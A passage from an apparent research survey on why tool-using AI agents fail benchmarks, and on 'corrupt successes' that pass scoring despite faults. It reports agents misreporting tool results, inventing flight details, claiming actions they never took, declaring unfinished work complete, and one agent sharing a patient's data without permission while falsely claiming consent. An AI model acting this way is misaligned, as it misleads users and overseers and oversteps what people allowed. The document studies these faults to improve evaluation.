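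False claims made up only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in those tasks can independently check the state of the device or service, which may be why the agents made fewer such claims. But the domains also differ in other ways, and Advani notes that establishing the cause would require more settings of this kind.

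## Do most failures lie in the tool calls or in what agents do with the results?

People often claim that agents fail mainly in execution, meaning that they understand the request but get the work wrong. Albayaydh and colleagues make a version of this claim in their synthesis, concluding that tool-calling errors concentrate in parameters and function names rather than in understanding of the task. The claim is hard to test because "execution" can mean either the tool call itself or everything the agent does between reading the request and giving its answer.

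Whether most failures are execution failures depends on how broadly the term is defined. Bandi and colleagues diagnosed about 6,900 failed runs on MCP-Atlas and found that tool calls were the main problem in 36.7% of them. Execution failures are therefore a minority if the term covers only tool calls, but they make up about 85% if it covers everything except misunderstanding the task, which accounted for 15.1%.

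### Eleven labels for a failed run

MCP-Atlas suits this question because its tasks make both the tool calls and the reasoning difficult. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing and checking each task. In the earlier example about an advertising paper and a company's campaigns, the agent needed one tool that searches papers and two Notion tools. Its nine distractors included three other Notion tools and three for the chat program Slack. The benchmark scores only the final answer, so an agent can make every call correctly and still fail.

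For each failed run, an LLM judge received the agent's trace, the reference trace and the missed claims, and chose the one label that best explained what was missing. The paper calls the first four labels in the table tool-call failures and the other seven "cognitive" failures.

| Label | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No tool use | Gives a historical date from memory | 10.5% |
| Failed error recovery | Repeats the same failing call five times | 10.3% |
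| Wrong tool | Searches Wikipedia for a fact that only the company database contains | 9.0% |
| Malformed call | Asks for the column "revenue" when its name is "Revenue_USD" | 6.9% |
| Early stopping | Answers one half of a two-part question | 18.7% |
| Task misunderstanding | Gives total revenue for the year, not the average for December | 15.1% |
| Faulty synthesis | Finds the right rows but averages the wrong column | 12.0% |
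| Misread output | Takes the wrong record from a list of ten | 7.6% |
| Invented fact | Writes 54,000 when the tool returned 45,000 | 4.1% |
| Logical error | Filters the right records by the wrong condition | 4.1% |
| Ignored constraint | Queries every year when the user asked only about 2017 | 1.7% |

Choosing the wrong tool or passing it bad parameters accounts for only 15.9% of failures. That figure includes calls that match the tool's schema but contain wrong values, because the malformed-call label covers those too. The hotel agent's call with May dates would therefore count as malformed, even though it matched the schema.

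The share of failures attributed to tool calls depends on which errors count as tool-call failures. *SING* (2026), a paper on how agents search for tools, counts misread output as a tool-use error. By that rule, tool-call failures would make up 44.3% of failures on MCP-Atlas. If a decision not to call any tool counted as a reasoning failure, the share would be 26.2%, so tool calls would account for less than half of failures in both cases.

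These shares also leave out smaller mistakes. Muse Spark, the best model in the study, passed 82.2% of tasks at the usual coverage threshold of 0.75 but 71.2% at 0.9. So in about 11% of its runs, the answer passed despite a noticeable gap or error that nobody diagnosed.

### How failures change as models improve

The mix of failures varies widely between models. The table shows nine of the 20 models, and each column after the pass rate gives a share of that model's failures.

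| Model | Pass rate | All tool-call failures | No tool use | Early stopping | Faulty synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 27.1% | 1.8% | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 34.6% | 9.1% | 3.8% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.2% | 27.9% | 1.6% | 42.8% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 28.5% | 4.4% | 36.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 33.2% | 13.0% | 3.6% | 19.8% |
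| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 23.9% | 3.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.1% | 50.4% | 22.9% | 16.5% | 7.9% |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 57.6% | 40.1% | 17.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 46.7% | 25.7% | 17.0% | 8.0% |

The common claim is true of o3 Pro even in the narrow sense. In 40.1% of its failures, or about 220 of the 1,000 tasks, it called no tool, although the tasks need outside data. The three weakest models (o3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5) account for roughly 60% of all no-tool failures. Without them, the share of failures with no tool use would drop from about a tenth to about 6%.

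Shares of failures can be misleading when the models fail at such different rates. As a share of all runs, tool-call failures ended 32% of o3 Pro's and 5% of Muse Spark's, while cognitive failures ended 24% of o3 Pro's and 13% of Muse Spark's. Stronger models have fewer failures of both kinds, but the difference is much larger for tool-call failures.

Bandi and colleagues also found that, among the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often stopped before they had all the data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely did, but they more often combined the data incorrectly. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, early stopping fell from about 122 tasks to 9, while failures from combining data incorrectly rose from 33 to 49 and runs without a tool call rose from 9 to 32. Total failures fell only from 294 to 247. A plausible explanation is that GPT-5.5 continues with tasks that GPT-5.4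 abandoned, then makes a different mistake.

This reading needs caution. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, which come from three different companies, all have early-stopping shares below 4%, while the other 17 models are at 11% or more. These three also have the lowest shares of wrong tools and the highest shares of malformed calls. The three companies may have fixed the same weakness at about the same time, but a change in the judge or its instructions between batches of models would produce the same pattern.

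### How a single label can mislead

The hotel agent asked for the price in May when the user wanted June. A judge could label this a malformed call because the value was wrong, an ignored constraint because the user had given the dates, or a task misunderstanding because the agent answered a question about another month. The first label would make the run a tool-call failure, while either of the others would make it a cognitive failure. In the paper's example of an ignored constraint, the agent leaves the year the user specified out of its query, which is also a call with bad parameters. LLM judges often disagree about such labels.

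The judge also has to pick one of the 11 labels for every failed run. No label covers a server outage, a badly written claim or a scoring mistake, so the judge has to attribute those failures to the agent too. Many runs contain several mistakes. The judge lists them all and marks which one caused the others, but the published shares count only the main label.

The rule for labelling failures also affects the result. *SING* assigns each failure to its earliest root cause, which favours mistakes near the start of the run. *ToolWeaver* (2026), which tests tool selection from a catalogue of 47,000 tools, checks first the number of steps, then the tool, then the parameters. It attributes 71% of failures on its simplest group of tasks to a wrong tool, and 95% on its most complex group. Only 4.9% of failures in the complex group count as parameter errors, a drop the paper calls artificial. A run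 that fails the tool check never reaches the parameter check, so its parameter errors aren't counted.

Choi and colleagues avoid this problem in their maths benchmark. Annotators read the traces and recorded every type of error in each run, and the paper reports how often the types occur together. The shares therefore don't add up to 100%, but nobody has to decide whether a wrong value or the bad reasoning behind it was the real failure.

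The types of failure also depend on the tasks. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tests agents with unreliable tools. In 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent kept calling tools after an error without recovering, and in 26.7% it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. These groups depend on cut-offs at the median number of calls, so the exact shares are somewhat arbitrary. Still, failed recovery was the main label in only 10.3% of failures on MCP-Atlas. A benchmark that breaks its tools will naturally produce more recovery failures. In Soni's test, where each task needs a single lookup, the most common failure was skipping tools. Such tasks leave the agent little to combine and few chances to stop halfway.

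### Toolathlon: errors that matter within a model but not between models

Li and colleagues used a simpler method in Toolathlon, counting visible errors in the traces of 17 models from 2025 without using a judge to explain each failure. They separately counted calls to tools that do not exist and calls that returned an error message, for example because of a bad parameter or a missing file.

Every model received some error messages, but how often a model received them did not correlate significantly with how many tasks it solved. Calls to invented tools seemed to matter more, and the leading models made few of them. But when Li and colleagues compared runs of the same model, most models succeeded less often in runs with errors than in runs without. The difference was largest for GPT-5.

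Both results can hold at once, as two invented models show:

| Model | Runs with an error | Success in those runs | Success in the other runs | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 45% | 60% | 48% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 35% | 29% |

Each model does 15 points worse in runs with an error than in runs without one. Model A has twice as many runs with errors but still solves far more tasks, because it does better than the other model in both kinds of run. A real model could resemble model A if it tries more things and learns from the error messages, which Toolathlon's harness passes back to the agent. Li and colleagues suggest that these messages help models understand how a tool works.

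Neither comparison measures how much errors contribute to failure. Within a model, harder tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures, so an error may be a sign of a difficult task as much as a cause of failure. With only 17 models, the comparison across models could easily miss a moderate correlation. Both counts also omit schema-valid errors, because these produce no error message.

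The failed runs that Li and colleagues describe mostly went wrong outside the tool calls. Claude 4 Sonnet had to collect the tasks of more than ten developers, but it did not look through all of their files and entered only 91 of 116 rows. Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse pop singles for every year of the 1940s. After 66 turns, it had finished only 1940, told the user that the same steps would work for the other nine years, and declared the task complete. DeepSeek V3.1 correctly identified a dataset's licence but never updated the dataset's page. It had an access token that allowed the update, but it kept trying a server that did not support updates and never wrote its own code to use the token.

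### SafeActBench: acting before the evidence is complete

An agent can also call the right tool with the right values at the wrong time. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies whether agents gather the necessary evidence before they do something with consequences, such as issuing a refund. Before refunding a duplicate charge, the agent must look up that charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that the rules allow a refund. If it reads the amount from a different charge for the same amount, the refund is unsupported, even if it is correct.

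Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 static cases, the agent only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In 175 cases, the agent has to investigate and then take no action. Another 131 cases require one action, and 264 require several actions that depend on one another. A program compares the trace with the evidence that each action requires. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with its usual harness and with a shared one called Inspect, for ten model-harness pairs. They ran every case three times.

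The table shows six of the ten pairs. The percentages in the last two columns cover only the one-action runs in which the agent attempted an action.

| Model and harness | Static cases correct | One-action cases correct | Stopped too early when no action was right | Acted too early | Succeeded when it acted on complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7% | 60.3% | 34.9% | 38.8% | 100.0% |
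| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5% | 52.7% | 29.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5% | 61.1% | 35.4% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 83.7% | 49.6% | 25.7% | 39.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9% | 58.8% | 21.7% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7% | 32.1% | 62.9% | 66.9% | 97.7% |

Once an agent had all the evidence, its action was nearly always right. Every model-harness pair except DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Inspect succeeded in at least 93.2% of these runs. Most failures began before the agent had all the evidence. For example, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code failed about 40% of the one-action cases, and in nearly all of those failures it acted before it finished investigating.

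In tasks with several actions, where each follows from the previous one, between 12.1% and 80.3% of runs reached an action with some requirement still unmet. Between 12.1% and 33.3% carried out at least one action but failed the task as a whole. Some runs are counted in both rates.

The static and interactive cases involve different tasks, so comparing them directly could mislead. Lin and colleagues therefore turned 100 one-action cases into static ones and gave both versions to three pairs. The pairs judged 95% to 99% of the static versions correctly but completed only 28% to 52% of the interactive ones.

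In a second comparison, both versions supplied a proposed action, and the score covered only the decision to allow it, block it or wait. The static version's advantage shrank to between 5 and 13 points for six of the eight pairs with usable results, was 22 points for another, and reversed for the last. Agents therefore often reach the right decision when they look up the evidence themselves. Much of the larger gap in the first comparison probably comes from having to prepare the action and from the strict rule that all required evidence must come first.

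That rule is demanding, since a one-action case requires 6.5 lookups on average and an agent fails if it omits one. But it is not arbitrary, because people who reviewed 300 actions disagreed with the program on only five of them about whether the evidence supported the action. The high success rates on complete evidence may slightly overstate how well the agents perform, because agents are more likely to gather all the evidence in easier cases.

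To test more directly what agents do with a disappointing result, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the one-action cases. Three pairs still acted in 20 to 23 of the 43 runs (46.5% to 53.5%). In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the missing record. Some agents may have used that tool to look up a different record, but most probably saw that the evidence was missing and acted anyway. A warning that missing evidence does not make an action safe had little effect. Oddly, the agents became more cautious when the requester assured them that the record had been checked, and the number of runs with an action fell to between 6 and 10.

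### Do small errors add up to failure?

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a popular explanation for failure in long tasks, which is that even a small error rate per step compounds until agents fail almost every long task. This explanation doesn't depend on where the mistakes happen. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N steps succeed is p^N. If p is 0.95, the chance of 20 correct steps is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that even at 0.99 per step, the chance drops below one half at 69 steps.

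The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on three assumptions that do not hold in real runs: that one wrong step ruins the run, that every step carries the same risk, and that the outcome of one step does not affect the next.

Agents can repair some of their errors. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps but repairs half of those mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 0.975, and its chance of completing a 20-step task rises to 0.60.

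Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never fails a step in half of its 20-step tasks and fails 10% of steps in the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 0.95, but it completes all the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones (0.9^20), or 56% overall.

Errors can also cluster, because one mistake makes another more likely. If the 0.95 is an average over all steps, clustering leaves more runs clean, since the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. If the 0.95 applies only to steps before the first mistake, the chance of a clean run is still 0.36, but clustering makes it harder to recover from that mistake.

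*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests this calculation with almost the same numbers. It gives agents short segments of work with software services, both alone and joined into chains. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments alone, so the calculation predicts that it would pass about 35% of 20-segment chains. It passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the benchmark does not repeat every check on the earlier segments of a chain. The paper attributes the rest to real competence. The calculation therefore predicts far too many failures here, although the result also shows that a score based mainly on the end of a run can miss earlier failures.

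Other evidence points to what agents do with the results. Albayaydh and colleagues argue that reliability falls faster than it would if the risk of error were the same at every step, because agents rarely notice an early mistake and undo it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 traces in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake. The paper also cautions that task difficulty may explain part of the pattern, since a hard task can cause both the first mistake and later ones.

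A task's length alone is a poor guide to its difficulty on Toolathlon. Li and colleagues divided the benchmark's tasks into three groups by average number of turns. Success was generally lower in groups with more turns, but the middle and longest groups were about equally hard, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better in the longest group than in the middle one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, concludes that assuming errors are independent is a useful baseline but not an established law. It reports that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that nobody can yet predict which. The same caution applies to the decline in performance with more tools on TRAJECT-Bench.

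### Does a run drift towards failure?

If errors build on one another, successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task should gradually diverge. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) looks for this in Toolathlon, using three runs by each of 22 models on the benchmark's 108 tasks. In 515 model-task pairs, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Comparing runs within each pair holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty constant.

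For each task, Lee collects the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. Lee then measures a run's overlap with this usual set by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in at least one. Suppose successful hotel agents usually use hotel search, price, currency and calendar tools. A run that skips the calendar and adds a weather tool shares three of five tools with that set, so its overlap is 0.6.

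Lee had enough data to compare 488 of the combinations. The overlap was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a success rate about 5 points higher. Lee also measured the difference at five points in the runs, using a slightly smaller sample:

| Share of the run completed | Overlap in successful runs minus overlap in failed runs |
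|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | +0.011 |
| 50% | +0.012 |
| 75% | +0.015 |
| 100% | +0.039 |

The difference is not statistically detectable until 75% of the way through the run, and only barely then. After one call outside the usual set, the chance that the next is also outside it rises by 22.7 points, from a baseline of 18.1% to about 41%. The rise is 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 in successful ones. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually from the usual path and that a single early mistake does not decide the outcome.

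The data fit gradual drift, but they don't rule out an early mistake, because Lee compares only the names of the tools. The hotel agent that asked for the price in May used exactly the right four tools. Its overlap would match that of an error-free run at every point and end at 1.0, even though the second call had already made the answer wrong. An early wrong value could therefore cause many of these runs to fail without appearing in the data.

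More than half of the final difference also appears in the last quarter of the run, where it is unclear what is cause and what is effect. In one task, the usual set has three tools, which fetch data, write a file and mark the task complete. A run that never writes the file overlaps less with this set, but the missing file is the failure itself, not its cause. Unusual calls may also follow one another because the agent chose a different but valid method that requires several unusual tools.

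Lee's example of drift looks more like a single wrong choice. GLM-4.6 made the same first five choices in two runs of the task. In one run, it wrote the file at the sixth step and succeeded. In the other, it fetched a web page instead, made 32 more calls outside the usual set, and ended without writing the file.

Lee suggests a monitor that would restart the third of runs with the lowest overlap once they are 75% complete. The estimated gain for the restarted runs is 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%, but Lee has not tested the monitor. The estimate assumes that a restarted run would match the overlap of successful runs, and that higher overlap causes success. It also covers only tasks that the model had sometimes solved, and a monitor in ordinary use wouldn't have that information.

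## How many scored successes rest on a faulty trace?

Runs that pass a benchmark can contain the same mistakes as runs that fail. The hotel agent that asked about May still reported the right cost when the June price was the same. Customer-service benchmarks are a good place to find such runs, because the agent is given written rules and the score mostly doesn't depend on whether it followed them. In tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, the agent gets the policy of an airline or a shop and talks to a customer played by a language model. The score depends mainly on the final state of the database.

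Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and tells the agent she booked it this morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should look up the booking date. If it cancels without checking and she is right, the cancellation is still correct and the database matches the reference.

An agent's false statement doesn't change the database. In one tau-bench run, a customer claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up and found that her membership was "regular", but then passed her to a human colleague with a note in which it described her as a Gold member. The benchmark required only that the agent look up her profile and change nothing, so the run got full marks. The colleague could easily have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

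An action can also be correct but unsupported. For example, SafeActBench, from Lin and colleagues, counts premature refunds as failures, although a check of the end state would pass them.

### Six checks on every success

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a pass with a fault of this kind a "corrupt success". They use a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation to look for corrupt successes in tau-bench's airline and retail tasks. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times. GPT-5 also served as the judge, reading each conversation together with the policy and the task's reference solution. Four of the judge's checks concern what Cao and colleagues call procedural integrity. The examples all come from runs that passed.

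| Check | What it asks | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy followed | Did the agent's actions keep to the rules? | A customer chose a travel certificate for a refund. The system refused it, and Kimi used the customer's gift card without asking again. |
| Policy stated correctly | Did the agent describe the rules as they are? | Kimi told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that does not exist. |
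| Claimed actions performed | Did the agent do what it told the customer it would do? | A customer agreed to a transfer to a human, but Mistral never called the transfer tool. |
| Data reported as observed | Do the facts in the agent's messages match the tool results? | The tool gave a departure time of 23:00, and Kimi told the customer 5 p.m. |

Two further checks test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Each of the six checks gives a 1 or a 0, and Cao and colleagues multiply these scores together with the benchmark's own 1 or 0 for success. A single 0 makes the product 0, so a run no longer counts as a success if the agent makes one wrong statement in a thirty-turn conversation.

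| Model and tasks | Success rate | Success rate after the six checks | Successes disqualified | Pass^4 | Pass^4 after the six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
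| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The checks disqualify between 27% and 78% of successes. They also change the ranking. On the retail tasks, Mistral scores 68% and Kimi 61% before the checks are applied, but Mistral drops to 16% and Kimi to 27% afterward.

Pass^4 falls to between 2% and 24%. It is a strict measure, since a fault in any of the four runs fails the task. GPT-5 succeeds at least once on 92% of retail tasks, and this falls only to 87% when the success must be clean. It can do most of these tasks cleanly, but not every time. Mistral's share falls from 84% to 36%, so on most tasks it had no clean success in four attempts.

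Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline runs that had passed the benchmark but failed the checks. They confirmed a real violation in 124 and rejected seven as false alarms, for example where the judge had classified a refusal as an approval. This is decent evidence that most of the judge's findings are real, but it can't show how many faults the judge missed, because they read only flagged runs. They didn't read all the flagged retail runs, but they confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 of the judge's findings.

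The most common fault differed by model. GPT-5 took actions or made decisions that the policy doesn't allow, Kimi misstated the policy, and Mistral misreported data, including by inventing flight details and adding up refunds incorrectly.

### When a trivial rule fills the count

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents a tool called AgentPex and reports an even higher figure. AgentPex uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules, then makes further calls to the same model to judge a trace against them. For the airline tasks in tau2-bench, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's replies and 36 about the order of its steps. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with a perfect benchmark score.

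However, 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's traces were of one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. An agent breaks this rule if it writes "I'll look that up for you" while looking something up, which rarely harms anyone. The paper does not report how many of the 48 traces would still have a violation without this rule, so the 83% is not a rate of serious faults.

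AgentPex also predicts a plan for each task and penalises departures from it. In one perfectly scored trace, Claude correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but did not look them up again, although the predicted plan required it. Checking is sensible because a tool can fail without reporting an error. But a language model wrote the plan, so it is a weaker standard than the airline's own policy.

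Counting violations can also obscure which ones matter most. Of the three models that Sharma and colleagues tested, o4-mini best followed the rules about the order of steps, scoring 81 out of 100 against 59 for Claude. But it was also the only model that changed customers' accounts without first verifying their identity, which it did seven times. A developer choosing by compliance score would have picked the model with this security problem. These counts include failed runs as well as successful ones.

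### Checks that the agent skipped

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) counts only one kind of fault, the near-miss, in which a run reaches the correct end state even though the agent changed data without first looking up something the policy required it to know.

The detector works on the finished trace. An existing tool, ToolGuard, has already turned the airline's policy into short programs that each decide whether a certain change is allowed. For every call that changed data, the detector reruns the matching program. When that program needs a fact, such as the date of a booking, the detector searches the earlier part of the trace for a call that returned it. Any such call counts, including one that listed all of the customer's bookings, but what the customer told the agent does not. If no earlier call returned the fact, the run is a near-miss.

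Six models each ran four times on each of 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of tau2-bench. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct end state | Near-misses, share of all runs | Near-misses, share of runs that changed data | Near-misses, share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 52.0% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 7.0% | 14.4% | 10% |
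| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 6.0% | 14.0% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 7.0% | 12.1% | 12% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 60.1% | 4.0% | 8.6% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.9% | 6.1% | 8.4% | 16% |

The paper's range of 8% to 17% is a share of all runs that changed data, including failed ones, because only runs that changed data can have a near-miss. Qwen2.5 72B changed data in 144 of its 200 runs but succeeded in only about 78, so its near-miss rate looks low next to the other models' but is among the highest as a share of successes.

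The detector's accuracy depends heavily on which model writes its search code. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7%. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 flagged exactly the same runs, and the team used that code for the main results. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17% to 20%, and most of its flags were wrong. The labels cover two of the six agents, so the rates for the other four are reliable only if Sonnet 4's code works equally well on those agents.

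Agents most often skipped the check that a new flight was still available before they moved a customer onto it. The tool that reports a flight's status was one of two that the researchers added to the benchmark. An agent could also get this information from an ordinary flight search, so requiring the check wasn't unreasonable, but the rate might have been lower with the original tools.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies the same idea to single calls. In runs that passed, a plain agent had skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its data-changing calls in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks. Results also vary with the runs and rules a researcher chooses. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, found that agents broke coded rules in 10 of 189 successful airline runs in one collection, and reports 17 of 98 in another.

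### Patients who never gave their consent

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, November 2026) is the newest study, covers current models and does not use an LLM judge. The researchers built its 47 simulated cases from the records of patient advocates, who help people get the care a doctor has recommended. The agent may have to find out which insurer pays for a walker, obtain a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. At each action, a program checks whether the agent has the necessary permission and evidence, and whether the case forbids the action. A language model still translates the agent's messages into operations the program can check, and the researchers did not measure how often it misread the messages in the scored runs.

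Fourteen models each attempted every case three times, and 921 of the 1,974 runs reached all the required outcomes. Of those 921 runs, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule. The most common fault was a missing permission, usually the patient's consent.

Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs, the highest share of any model, but it broke a rule in 36% of those runs. GPT-5.6 Terra broke a rule in 14% of its successful runs, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 each did so in 40%. Kimi K3 drops from fourth place to joint seventh when the scoring includes the rules. However, the six best models are too close together to rank on so few cases, and Vasudevan and colleagues don't rank them.

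In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter and allowed Opus 5 to contact his doctor's office. The agent ticked a box on the consent form confirming that he had reviewed how to withdraw consent, though it had never discussed this with him. It then gave his date of birth and insurance number to a wheelchair clinic, which he had not authorised it to contact, and told the clinic that he had signed a consent for this.

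When the same model completed the same case both with and without a violation, the run with the violation took six more steps on average, so agents weren't breaking rules to save effort. Models also repeated their faults. Where a model acted without permission in a case, it did so in at least two of its three attempts 68% of the time, which suggests these weren't random slips. Many of the agents had read a guide on when to ask for consent, but they still broke the rule in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of runs in which they hadn't read it.

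### Should a faulty success count as a failure?

The all-or-nothing gate treats every violation alike. Kimi lost one success because it told a customer that a basic economy ticket can't be modified and did not mention the exception for cabin upgrades. That counts as much as charging the wrong card. Cao and colleagues accept this criticism and suggest weighting violations by risk, but neither they nor the other teams estimate how much harm the violations would have done. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) is more lenient. It reports ordinary success and "valid" success side by side, and counts a forbidden action only if it took effect. That rule would exclude many trivial violations, along with every false statement to a customer.

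A second concern is that language models identified the violations in two of these studies, and in Procedure-Aware Evaluation GPT-5 graded its own runs. Any bias from self-grading would probably favour GPT-5, which did come out best. But faulty successes are not an artefact of LLM judges, because the near-miss detector and BABA-Bench also find them, using programs to check whether a rule was broken.

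The benchmark's policy can also conflict with its scoring. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a non-cancellable ticket. GPT-5 refused to cancel it, change the flight or add insurance. It then offered her a new booking, which the policy permits. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking, and the run passed. If it had made the booking, the run would have failed, because the reference database contains no new reservation.

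Cao and colleagues blame the simulator for the missing booking, though they also fault GPT-5 for trying to transfer the customer after she had refused. The customer in Mistral's run ended the conversation in the same way, but Cao and colleagues blame Mistral for not carrying out a change afterward. That run deserved to be disqualified anyway, because Mistral had quoted the price for one passenger, $1,197, as the total for three.

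Finally, one might object that users care only about the result. This is persuasive for skipped checks, since a real Gold member who gets her discount loses nothing if the agent never verified her status. It is much less persuasive for false statements, because what the agent tells the customer is part of the result. Kimi's passenger would have arrived at the airport six hours early. Another customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, and Mistral charged his gift card $209. The database matched the reference and the run passed, but the customer would not call that a success.

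In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues read, misstated policy and misreported data make up about 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. In many of the runs with these errors, the result itself was bad in a way that the benchmark doesn't measure.

The best reason to care about skipped checks is that they will eventually cause errors, even if they haven't yet. Suppose 3 in 100 customers who ask to cancel are wrong about when they booked. An agent that never looks up the date will wrongly refund those three, but it will get a perfect score on a benchmark where every customer gives the right date. Customers may also learn to exploit the missing check. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that gives Gold members a discount. When a customer mentioned being a Gold member, nearly every model they tested accepted the claim without checking it.

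Some rules exist to prevent rare but serious harms. An identity check, for example, protects accounts from the few callers who don't own them. Most callers do own the account, so an agent that skips the check will nearly always reach the right end state. Testing only the end state of ordinary calls would therefore make the check look unnecessary.

### Which figures survive

The 83% from AgentPex is not a valid measure of harm, because violations of a message-format rule dominate the count. The other figures are more reliable, but they need adjustment.

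| Study | Published figure | After adjustment | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure-Aware Evaluation | 27% to 78% of successes | Airline only: 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi, about 75% for Mistral | Mixes minor and serious violations |
| Near-Miss | 8% to 17% of runs that changed data | 7% to 16% of successes | One airline benchmark, and only skipped lookups |
| BABA-Bench | 28% of successes | 23% of successes | 47 cases, chosen to be challenging |

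The adjustment to Procedure-Aware Evaluation removes the false alarms that Cao and colleagues found by hand, which barely changes the result. The adjustment to BABA-Bench leaves out seven hard cases in which 52 runs reached every outcome but none followed all the rules. In each of those cases, nearly all the agents missed the same permission. That could be a real blind spot, or the cases may make the requirement too hard to find. Without those seven cases, 202 of 869 successes still broke a rule.

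The near-miss rates are the lowest because they cover the narrowest fault, and they don't measure what the agent told the customer. BABA-Bench is the most relevant evidence for current models. Its figure could also be too low, since the program leaves out 134 rules of conduct that need human judgment.

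## What does each way of scoring a run see and miss?

Whether an evaluator detects a fault depends on what it checks. In the original run of the invented hotel booking, the agent looked up the price for May instead of June, so it reported a cost of 216 euros when the true cost was 279 euros. It then saved the correct June dates to the calendar.

Three variants of this run help distinguish the methods. In the lucky run, the hotel charges the same in May as in June, so the agent reports the correct 279 euros. In the misreported run, all four calls are right, but the agent swaps two digits and tells the user 297 euros. In the shortcut run, the agent finds a different tool that gives the June price in euros, so it needs only three calls and correctly reports 279.

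| Method | Original | Lucky | Misreported | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge asks whether the answer is plausible | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Script compares the answer with the true cost | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Script checks the calendar | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Script matches tool names with a reference trace | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Script matches parameters with a reference trace | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
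| Script checks that every call could run | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Script looks for the reported cost in the tool results | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Only the shortcut run is sound, and no single method distinguishes it from the other three. Comparing the answer with the true cost catches both wrong answers, but it passes the lucky run and doesn't show why the original run failed. Matching tool names gives full marks to the three faulty runs and half marks to the shortcut run.

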